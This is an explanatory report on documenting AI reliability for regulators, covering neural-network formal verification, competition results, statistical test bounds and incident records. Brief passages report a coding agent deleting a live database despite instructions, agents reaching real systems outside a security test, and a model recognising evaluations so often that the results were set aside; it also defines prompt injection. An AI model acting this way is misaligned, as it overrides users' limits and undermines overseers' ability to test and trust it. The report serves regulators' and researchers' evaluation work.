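# Documenting the technical reliability of AI systems for regulators: formal verification and incident records

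## What regulators ask about an AI system, and what can count as evidence

Makers of aircraft, medicines and power stations have to show a public authority that their products work dependably, and the authority bases its decision on that evidence. Some governments have begun to ask the same of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). These companies can offer two kinds of evidence: mathematical proofs or statistical bounds, which engineers work out before anyone uses the system, and records of what went wrong in testing and in use.

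A regulator that receives such material did not build the system and often cannot inspect it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, notes that developers know which data went into training, which safety problems arose during development, and how the model did on internal tests, but outsiders mostly do not. Developers have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property. Public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld a bad result, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out. Even a regulator with full access would face a further difficulty because of the way these systems work.

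### The systems and the people who answer for them

Most current AI rests on neural networks, which are long calculations arranged in layers. Each node in a layer takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It runs the network on many examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. An inspector can therefore read every weight and still not find a rule that separates a pedestrian from a lamp post, because nobody wrote one.

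A small network may do a single job, such as sorting pictures of road signs. A general-purpose model is a much larger network, with billions or trillions of weights, that can summarise a contract, write software or describe a photograph. People use systems built around one or more models. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Evidence about the model does not necessarily apply to the system, because a filter or a tool can change the outcome.

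An agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal, taking a series of actions with limited human supervision. A person can read a chatbot's wrong answer and ignore it, but an agent's wrong action may have taken effect before anyone sees it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In 2026, several agents under security testing also reached real systems outside the test.

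Four parties supply, check or demand the evidence. The developer trains the model or builds the system. The laws single out "frontier developers", the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and each law sets its own threshold. The deployer puts the system to use, often relying on another company's model, as a retailer might for a customer-service chatbot. An auditor is an independent outsider who checks the developer's claims, ideally with access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues report that, in practice, developers grant this access through individual contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the auditor's findings. The regulator is the public authority that enforces requirements and may demand evidence from the others.

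### Reliability and the properties people confuse with it

The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition of reliability from an international standard. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) it is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Engineers turn that ability into a number. Reliability is then the probability that a system does what is required of it, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. If each use fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the reliability over *n* uses is

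R(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

A system with a 99% chance of succeeding on each use has only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 independent uses without a failure.

A reliability figure can't be interpreted without knowing what counts as a failure and which conditions apply. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires any reliability claim to have a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs and surroundings for which the claim holds) and documented evidence. For agents, the definition of failure has to cover more than the final result. The paper counts an agent as failing if it completes its task through an unauthorised action, and as behaving reliably if it stops and calls for a human because it lacks the information.

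Accuracy is a narrower measure of how close outputs come to the correct ones, usually expressed for AI as the share of answers that are right. Two agents can be equally accurate but differ greatly in how dependable they are. Suppose each succeeds in 60% of its attempts at a set of ten tasks. The first always solves the same six tasks and always fails the other four, while the second has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of repeated runs that succeed, and then average over tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.04. A business could assign the first agent the six tasks it always solves, but there are no tasks that the second agent solves reliably.

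They applied this and eleven other measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and the middle of 2026, running each task five times. Over that period, accuracy rose a great deal but overall reliability rose only a little. They use "reliability" to cover consistency, robustness and a model's ability to predict its own failures, so the result is not a failure probability in the engineering sense. It also comes from just two sets of tasks, of 165 and 26 tasks. It is still a good reason not to accept an accuracy score as a measure of reliability.

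Robustness is the ability to maintain performance when conditions vary. An image classifier that labels 98 of 100 clean photographs correctly, but only 49 after someone adds noise that a human viewer would hardly notice, is accurate but not robust. Rabanser and colleagues express robustness as the ratio of accuracy under disturbance to accuracy without it (capped at 1), which here would be 0.5. Real image models also misclassify when the background lighting shifts. Many of the agents in the 15-model comparison did worse when the same instruction was worded differently, though most of them coped well with technical faults such as a tool timing out. NIST adds that accuracy and robustness can conflict, so improving one may reduce the other.

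A system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has worked on software in dangerous machinery for nearly 40 years, argues in a column in Communications of the ACM that people constantly mistake reliability for safety. A chemical plant can make its product without interruption while poisoning the land around it. A gun that fires whenever someone pulls the trigger is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping centre, but firing it is safe only in the desert. In her view, safety is a property of the whole system in its setting, never of the software alone. The Ariane 4's guidance software was safe in that rocket, but when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, the rocket exploded.

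A secure system resists deliberate interference. It prevents unauthorised access and use, which protects the confidentiality of its data, the integrity of its operation and its availability to authorised users. An agent that reliably handles thousands of ordinary web pages in tests is still insecure if it obeys a malicious instruction that an attacker has hidden in a page, a technique called prompt injection.

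A system can also be reliable, robust and secure and still do damage because its authorised user wants it to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that new AI models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. The more dependably a model finds such flaws, the more useful it is both to owners who want to repair them and to attackers who want to exploit them. A standards document from the Bureau of Indian Standards warns that a reliability assessment does not establish whether an output is factually correct, fair, safe, secure, ethical or robust. A regulator that cares about any of these properties has to ask about it separately.

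### Proofs, tests and records

Evidence about reliability comes as proof over all inputs in a set, as statistics from tests, or as records of operation.

Proof begins with a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Formal verification then consists in proving mathematically that a model of the system meets the specification for every input in a stated set. ("Model" here means a mathematical description, which for a neural network is the calculation itself.) In symbols, for a system *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *S*, the claim is

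for every x in X, f(x) lies in S.

A proof of this kind covers every input in *X*, including sets too large to test. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 greyscale picture can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, roughly a 1 followed by 374 zeros. A successful proof covers them all, so there is no sampling error. It does not cover inputs outside *X* or properties outside the specification. Producing one takes specialists with access to the network's weights, usually the developer or a research group working with it, although an auditor with the same access can check the result. Verifiers do this for small neural networks. The Singapore Consensus calls methods of this kind neither common nor practical at present for the most capable general-purpose models, though it sees a use for them on the code around a model, including the software meant to contain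 it.

Testers can run a system on a sample of cases, count the failures and infer how often it would fail on other cases of the same sort. The result is a statistical guarantee if it sets an upper limit on the failure rate, with a stated level of confidence and stated assumptions about how the testers drew the sample. This method does not require access to the system's internals, so it can be used on models of any size, and developers, auditors, government institutes and universities all produce test results. It cannot, however, establish that a system behaves correctly in every case. Leveson mentions an aircraft collision-avoidance system with an estimated 10⁴⁰ possible states, of which any test programme covers only a tiny fraction.

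The weak point is usually the phrase "of the same sort", because a system may behave differently in use than it did in testing. Bengio and colleagues describe a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores (results on standard test sets) still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Recent models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked on being in an evaluation so often that Apollo declined to treat its own results as reliable evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. Most reliability statistics were developed for things like turbine blades, which cannot detect a test and change their behavior in response.

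Records of operation mostly avoid that problem because they come from the conditions in which the system is actually used. They include logs, which are time-ordered records of a system's inputs, outputs, actions and state, and reports of incidents, which are events in which a system caused harm or broke a stated limit. Deployers and developers hold the logs, while incident reports may also come from users, journalists or outside researchers. One well-documented failure is enough to refute a claim that the failure cannot happen, and a good log may show how it happened. A record with no failures is much weaker evidence, since failures may have gone unnoticed.

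An incident record can yield a failure rate only if it also includes a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, hours of operation or tasks completed. Pan and colleagues examined 479 cases in which self-driving test cars from four companies dropped out of autonomous mode on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Ranking the companies by number of events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile. The mileage was on file for these cars, but nobody publishes an equivalent figure for most AI incidents, and a rising count may reflect worse systems, more use or more diligent reporting.

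All such evidence becomes outdated. Changing the prompt, the model, a tool or a permission can invalidate what a company showed about the earlier configuration, so Pan and colleagues want every such change documented and the affected parts retested. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

### The evidence dilemma

Proofs and test results can be produced before a system is released to the public, but records of its operation accumulate only afterwards. For general-purpose models, proof is infeasible and test results are open to doubt, so a regulator that insists on solid evidence may have to wait until the harm it wanted to prevent has happened.

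*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the "evidence dilemma" that governments face. AI changes so quickly that a government that responds early risks entrenching ineffective policies, while one that delays could leave society open to serious harm. The term is older than the report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes a version from the first international safety report, in which early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary" and late ones might come after a sudden leap in capabilities had made mitigation impossible. The Carnegie version rightly adds that ineffective policies may last. A useless rule does little harm if it lapses after a year, but rules seldom lapse, and major legislation takes years to draft and pass while the best systems improve from month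 to month.

In practice, the dilemma can favour waiting over acting. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that calls for more evidence helped to delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s, and that too high a standard of proof leads to systematic neglect of certain risks. They propose that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence.

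Much of the missing evidence about AI systems is already in company files, and a government can require its disclosure without first deciding how dangerous the technology is. This eases the dilemma of whether to regulate before the evidence is in, which is hardest when governments can't affect how soon evidence arrives. California's law on frontier AI takes this approach. It lets companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. Early choices could still become entrenched. Someone has to decide which companies must disclose, in how much detail, and which incident reports officials should look at first, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect California's current answers to shape how it manages AI risks for years.

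## Proving a property of a neural network

A verifier is a program that takes a neural network *f*, a set *X* of inputs, and a property *P* that every output should have. It must either prove that P(f(x)) holds for every x in *X* or find a counterexample, an x in *X* for which it fails. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of these methods, calls the condition on the inputs the precondition and the condition on the outputs the postcondition.

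Most verifiers combine a description of the network with the negation of the property and check whether any input in *X* satisfies both. If no input does, the property holds. The run can also end without an answer because the method was too coarse or time ran out.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every property in its scope. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A sound but incomplete verifier is still useful because any proof it produces is valid. An "unknown" result is not evidence for or against the network.

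The property that researchers verify most often is local robustness. An image classifier computes a score fᵢ for each label *i* and picks the label with the highest score. Let x be a picture whose correct label is c, and let ε be the largest disturbance to allow. The network is robust at x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x′) = c.

Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single input number, and argmax is the label with the highest score. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 shades, ε = 1/255 lets every pixel become one shade lighter or darker. The formula covers only images within ε of one picture, so each picture needs its own proof.

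### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a fixed function used in many networks. It leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5.

Interval arithmetic is the cheapest method. It works out the range of each quantity in turn:

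- x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does x₂ − x₁.
- h₁ therefore lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂.
- y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

Since 2 is greater than 1.5, this does not prove the property. It doesn't refute it either, because no input gives y = 2. h₁ equals 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and h₂ equals 1 only when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. The intervals keep the range of each unit but not the relationship between the units. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this family can make "stupid mistakes" through over-approximation but work well in practice.

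Splitting the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂ restores the connection:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = x₂ − x₁, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is again at most 1.

Every input falls under one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1. This proves the property for infinitely many inputs without running the network.

### How the number of cases grows

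A ReLU is active when it passes its input through and inactive when it returns zero. If the bounds show that its input is always positive or always negative, its state is known and it behaves linearly. Otherwise, it is undecided. Once a verifier has assigned a state to every undecided unit, the whole network is linear and a standard algorithm can check it quickly. But each undecided unit has two possible states, so *n* of them can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

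The count is often much lower in practice. The worked example has two undecided units and so four combinations, but the units can be both active or both inactive only when x₁ = x₂, which left two cases to check.

No known method guarantees such savings. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which places it among a large family of problems for which nobody has a method that is always fast. Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each demanding that at least one of three statements be true, and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

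1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 when at least one of the three statements is true and 0 when none is. A network can compute this for every clause and add up the results. With *k* clauses, the total reaches *k* only if the puzzle has a solution. (A few extra units force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that quickly decided whether the output could reach *k* would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Anyone who buys a complete verifier should expect it to be very slow on some networks.

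### Exact methods: Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

The simplex algorithm, which dates from the 1940s, finds values that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. A network's weighted sums fit this form but its ReLUs do not. Katz and colleagues extended simplex to handle them and named the result Reluplex. It works as follows:

1. Write every weighted sum as an equation, with two variables for each ReLU, one for the number going in and one for the number coming out. Restrict the inputs to *X* and require the output to violate the property.
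2. Start with every variable at zero, even though this may break some of the limits.
3. Bring any variable that lies outside its limits back inside, using the ordinary moves of simplex.
4. Look for a ReLU whose two variables do not match, and change one of them so that they do. If this pushes another variable outside its limits, return to step 3.
5. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split the problem in two, with the unit active in one half and inactive in the other.

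An assignment of values that satisfies every constraint is a counterexample. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds. Postponing the splits makes the search more efficient. Reluplex also tightens the bounds on each variable during the search, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs determined the state of all the others.

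Mixed-integer programming reaches the same answer through a general-purpose optimiser. It gives each undecided ReLU a switch *d* that can only be 0 or 1. If ẑ is the number going in, z the number coming out, and *l* and *u* are known lower and upper limits on ẑ, the encoding is

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u·d, z ≤ ẑ − l·(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces z = ẑ, and d = 0 forces z = 0. In the worked example, *l* is −1 and *u* is 1 for both units, and the optimiser searches for a solution with y > 1.5. If the switches are 1 and 0, y equals x₁ − x₂, and if they are 0 and 1, y equals x₂ − x₁. Equal switches require x₁ = x₂ and give y = 0. Since y never exceeds 1 in any of these cases, no solution exists and the property holds.

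Both methods describe the network exactly, so they are sound and complete as long as the arithmetic is also exact, but they can take exponential time. Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that the speed of the mixed-integer method depends heavily on how tight *l* and *u* are, so some tools do extra computation to tighten those limits first.

### Faster methods: bound propagation and branch and bound

Linear bound propagation keeps much of the speed of intervals but loses less information. It encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines:

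α·ẑ ≤ ReLU(ẑ) ≤ u·(ẑ − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The verifier substitutes these lines through the network, layer by layer, until it has a linear bound on the output in terms of the inputs. It can then easily find the bound's largest value by setting each input to one end of its range.

In the worked example, the upper lines are h₁ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + ½ and h₂ ≤ ½(x₂ − x₁) + ½. Adding them cancels the x terms and leaves y ≤ 1, so linear bounds prove the property without any splitting, which intervals could not do.

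Linear bounds can also be too loose. When x₁ = x₂, the line allows h₁ to be ½, although its true value is 0. Suppose the network's output were y + x₁ + x₂ and the property required it to stay at or below 2.5. The linear bound would then be 1 + x₁ + x₂, which can reach 3, so the proof would fail. Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ makes the proof work, because the output is 2x₁ in one case and 2x₂ in the other, and neither can exceed 2.

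Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier quickly computes a bound for the whole problem and stops if that proves the property. If not, it splits an undecided unit, or the range of an input, and bounds each part again. It keeps splitting the unproved parts until it has proved them all or found a counterexample. The procedure is complete for ReLU networks because the network is linear on any part with no undecided units, so the bound there can be exact. The running time depends on how many splits the bounds make unnecessary.

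The leading tool of this kind is alpha-beta-CROWN. The "alpha" is the slope α in the formula above. Every value between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the program can search for the slopes that give the tightest final bound and still be sound. The "beta" is an adjustable multiplier used to handle splits. After a split, a certain unit is known to be active, but ordinary bound propagation cannot make full use of that fact, and earlier tools passed the problem to a slow linear-programming solver. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) instead attaches a multiplier to each split and builds it into the bound, so graphics processors can handle many parts of the problem at once. On standard robustness problems, the method was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear-programming solvers.

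### The ACAS Xu proofs of 2017

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether it would fit on certified aircraft hardware. The developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes in total.

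Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system advises the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Because the networks' inputs vary continuously, no number of simulations could rule out bad advice between the tested points.

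One of the ten properties the team wrote covers the case where another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. In that case the network must not output "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, averaging about 11 minutes per network.

The ten properties gave 171 problems, because some applied to many networks and others to just one. Reluplex proved 130 of them, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on 5. The problems it solved took just over ten days of computing in total, and one proof about a single network took 50 hours. In a simpler trial of eight problems with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. The best of the general-purpose solvers, the commercial optimiser Gurobi, solved three.

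Thirty-five of the 36 counterexamples concerned a rule that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the specification. The remaining counterexample showed a real disagreement between the network and the original table. Simulations had already shown this disagreement, and the plan was to retrain the network.

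The team also tested robustness around five input points in one network. For one of these points, the proof took 6 seconds with a disturbance of 0.01 and about four hours with 0.1. A larger region usually leaves more units undecided, so a developer who wants quick proofs has a reason to choose small regions. A regulator should therefore check the size of *X* before relying on a claim that a property was proved.

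Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex algorithm is sound and complete, but the program they ran used rounded arithmetic for speed. It checked the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps, which they said increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness. None of the ten properties guaranteed that an aircraft following the network's advice would avoid a collision. Later work that analyzed the network and aircraft together as a closed loop exposed this gap.

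### What verifiers could solve in 2026

Researchers have compared their verification tools every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results, which were presented in July. Each problem consists of one network, one property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing.

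The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, with an average time limit of about 140 seconds. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 problems (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems under a limit of 116 seconds per problem, including the five that Reluplex had not solved.

The results vary a great deal between sets of problems. This selection shows how alpha-beta-CROWN did:

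| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
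| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameters, mostly weights, are the numbers adjusted during training. The smallest networks in the competition had about 100 of them and the largest, VGG-16, had 138 million. Size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, some of which allowed only one pixel to change, but left more than a third of the problems on the tiny transformers unsolved. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers.

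The 94% is also not the chance of success on a network that a company might submit to a regulator. The entrants vote on which sets of problems go into the main track, and the people who propose a set often remove cases that a simple method can already prove, which tends to lower the winner's share. The sentence classifiers, which are very small, raise it. They supply almost a third of the problems, and without them the share falls to 91%.

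Developers can make proofs easier by training a network with verification in mind, but this reduces its accuracy. One set of problems in the competition uses six image classifiers trained this way. Some of them classify CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. One CIFAR-10 model, built to withstand disturbances of 2/255, labels 83.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and the verifier could certify 66.0% of the pictures as both correct and robust. For a model of the same design built for disturbances of 8/255, the figures are only 57.2% and 35.5%. Even after such training, alpha-beta-CROWN failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 5% of 60,000 problems across the six models.

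### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is itself a program and may have bugs. Alpha-beta-CROWN had one answer marked as incorrect, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. An early version of Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

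These counts probably miss some errors. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but the competition has no comparable test for a claimed proof and normally accepts it unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems, while the winner proved only 123. The people who proposed those problems had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's extra proofs may be correct, but the competition provides little evidence that they are.

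Some problem sets address this weakness. One turns 3-SAT puzzles with known answers into networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof, and another hides counterexamples where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. It would be better for each verifier to write out its proof in a form that a small, separate program can check, which Ladner and colleagues describe as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until verifiers do this, a regulator who receives a proof from a developer should at least ask for the name and version of the tool, and for a second run with an unrelated tool.

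### The distance to language models

The networks in these competitions are far smaller than today's language models. In *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, Manino (2026) mentions language models with 8 billion parameters in connection with computing on encrypted data. Those models are 58 times the size of VGG-16, and a trillion-parameter model would be about 7,000 times the size of VGG-16.

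Even this comparison flatters the verifiers, because VGG-16 has a simpler design. Language models are transformers, in which the network computes from the input itself how much weight each part of the input gets. This involves multiplying varying quantities together and passing them through smooth curves, so the neat division of a ReLU into two states no longer applies. The competition's main transformer problems use models with at most 76,000 parameters, less than a hundred-thousandth of 8 billion. To make them verifiable at all, their designers cut the number of layers and replaced one of the standard operations with a simpler one. (Some image generators in the competition also contain transformer parts and are much larger, but only five of their inputs vary.)

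Text is also difficult to verify because a useful guarantee for a chatbot might have to cover every message up to some length, whereas a robustness proof for a picture covers only a small box around it. Models read text as tokens, which are word fragments, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token messages. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model, without using its internal structure, may in the worst case have to try every one. A practical proof would need to cover a set of messages that a compact rule can describe.

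The sentence classifiers in the competition are an example of how researchers get round the problem for now. They recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model converts each sentence and its paraphrases into lists of numbers, the researchers draw a box around those lists, and the verifier checks that a small classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. In 662 of the 1,080 problems, the classifier gave a wrong answer somewhere in the box. Such a counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, since most points in the box don't come from text. A proof is also limited, because it covers the small classifier but not the language model in front of it, and another paraphrase could fall outside the box.

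Formal verification of transformers is at an early stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certificates for parts of the first layer of BERT-tiny, a miniature language model, and describes what would be needed to extend them to every layer of models like BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Newcomb and Ochoa, in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025. They found that scaling formal methods to large and complex models was a persistent problem, and listed language models among the subjects for future research.

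Researchers therefore use other methods for large language models. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), a paper on tighter bounds for transformers, surveys these methods. One certifies a filter placed around the model against a limited class of malicious additions to a prompt. Some monitor an agent as it runs and block actions that break an explicit rule. Others give only statistical guarantees over prompts drawn from a stated source.

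## Statistical guarantees from testing

A statistical guarantee puts an upper limit on how often a system fails, whereas a proof rules out failure for every input it covers. A system guaranteed to fail at most once in 1,000 uses may still fail 1,000 times a day if people use it a million times a day, and the guarantee does not identify which uses will fail.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose testers run a system on *n* cases, drawn independently from the same source as the cases it will meet in use, and see no failures. If the system fails with probability *p* on each case, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers look for the value of *p* that would make a clean run only 5% likely:

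(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system handles n randomly sampled test cases without a failure, testers can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995 cases without a failure. If the test plan allows one failure, they need about 4,740 cases.

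The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. If developers submitted many systems that each had a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 uses, about 5% of them would pass by luck. A developer who tests 20 such versions separately has a 64% chance that at least one passes, and could report only that one. A regulator therefore needs to know about every test run, including failed ones.

The bound also depends on the trials being independent. Suppose the 2,995 cases are five runs each of 599 tasks, and an agent always gets the same result on the same task. The repeats add no information, so the testers effectively have 599 trials and the bound rises to about 1 in 200. The bound also assumes accurate grading. If the checker misses half of all failures, 2,995 trials with no recorded failures support a bound of 1 in 500.

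### Testing for very rare failures

Engineers have traditionally wanted life-critical systems, such as aircraft controls, to have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ over a mission of one to ten hours. By the zero-failure bound, showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years, of failure-free testing.

Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They used a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. At that rate, testers running one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, they would wait 114 years.

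Even if developers extrapolate from the improvement as they fix faults, testing can still take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation with data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A line fitted to the trend implied that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target for a system that handles ten inputs a second. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, even if the trend continued that far.

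Fast testing helps in some cases, because the number of inputs matters more than the number of hours. A system that acts once a day, but takes testers a tenth of a second to run, would need about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target. But flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. Testers also have to decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that only fairly modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

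Cars fail more often than aircraft controls are allowed to, but showing statistically that they are safe still takes a great deal of driving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

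Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now driven a distance of this order. It reports more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. At 220.6 million miles, Waymo wrote that it still had too few miles for a separate result on deaths. Its cars drove all of these miles on public roads without a driver, so the data could not have helped a regulator decide whether to allow driverless cars on those roads initially.

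### Randomised smoothing

A low failure rate on random cases is no protection against someone who picks the worst case. Randomised smoothing uses random samples to rule out a change of label anywhere within a certain distance of an input. It replaces an image classifier with a "smoothed" one, which works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
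2. Run the original classifier on every copy.
3. Return the label that comes up most often.

Let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If *p* is more than one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every picture closer to the original than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result in 2019. A normal variable has probability *p* of falling below the point Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations above its mean. For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

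Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to shift every pixel of a 28-by-28 picture by about 0.04, which is ten shades out of 256.

The formula comes from the worst possible layout of the labels, in which a flat boundary separates the winning label from another label. The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture. If 99% of the cloud lies on the winning side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 1.16. Moving the picture that far towards the boundary leaves only half the cloud on the winning side. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other layout lets a shorter move reduce the winning label's share to half, so the label keeps its majority everywhere inside the radius.

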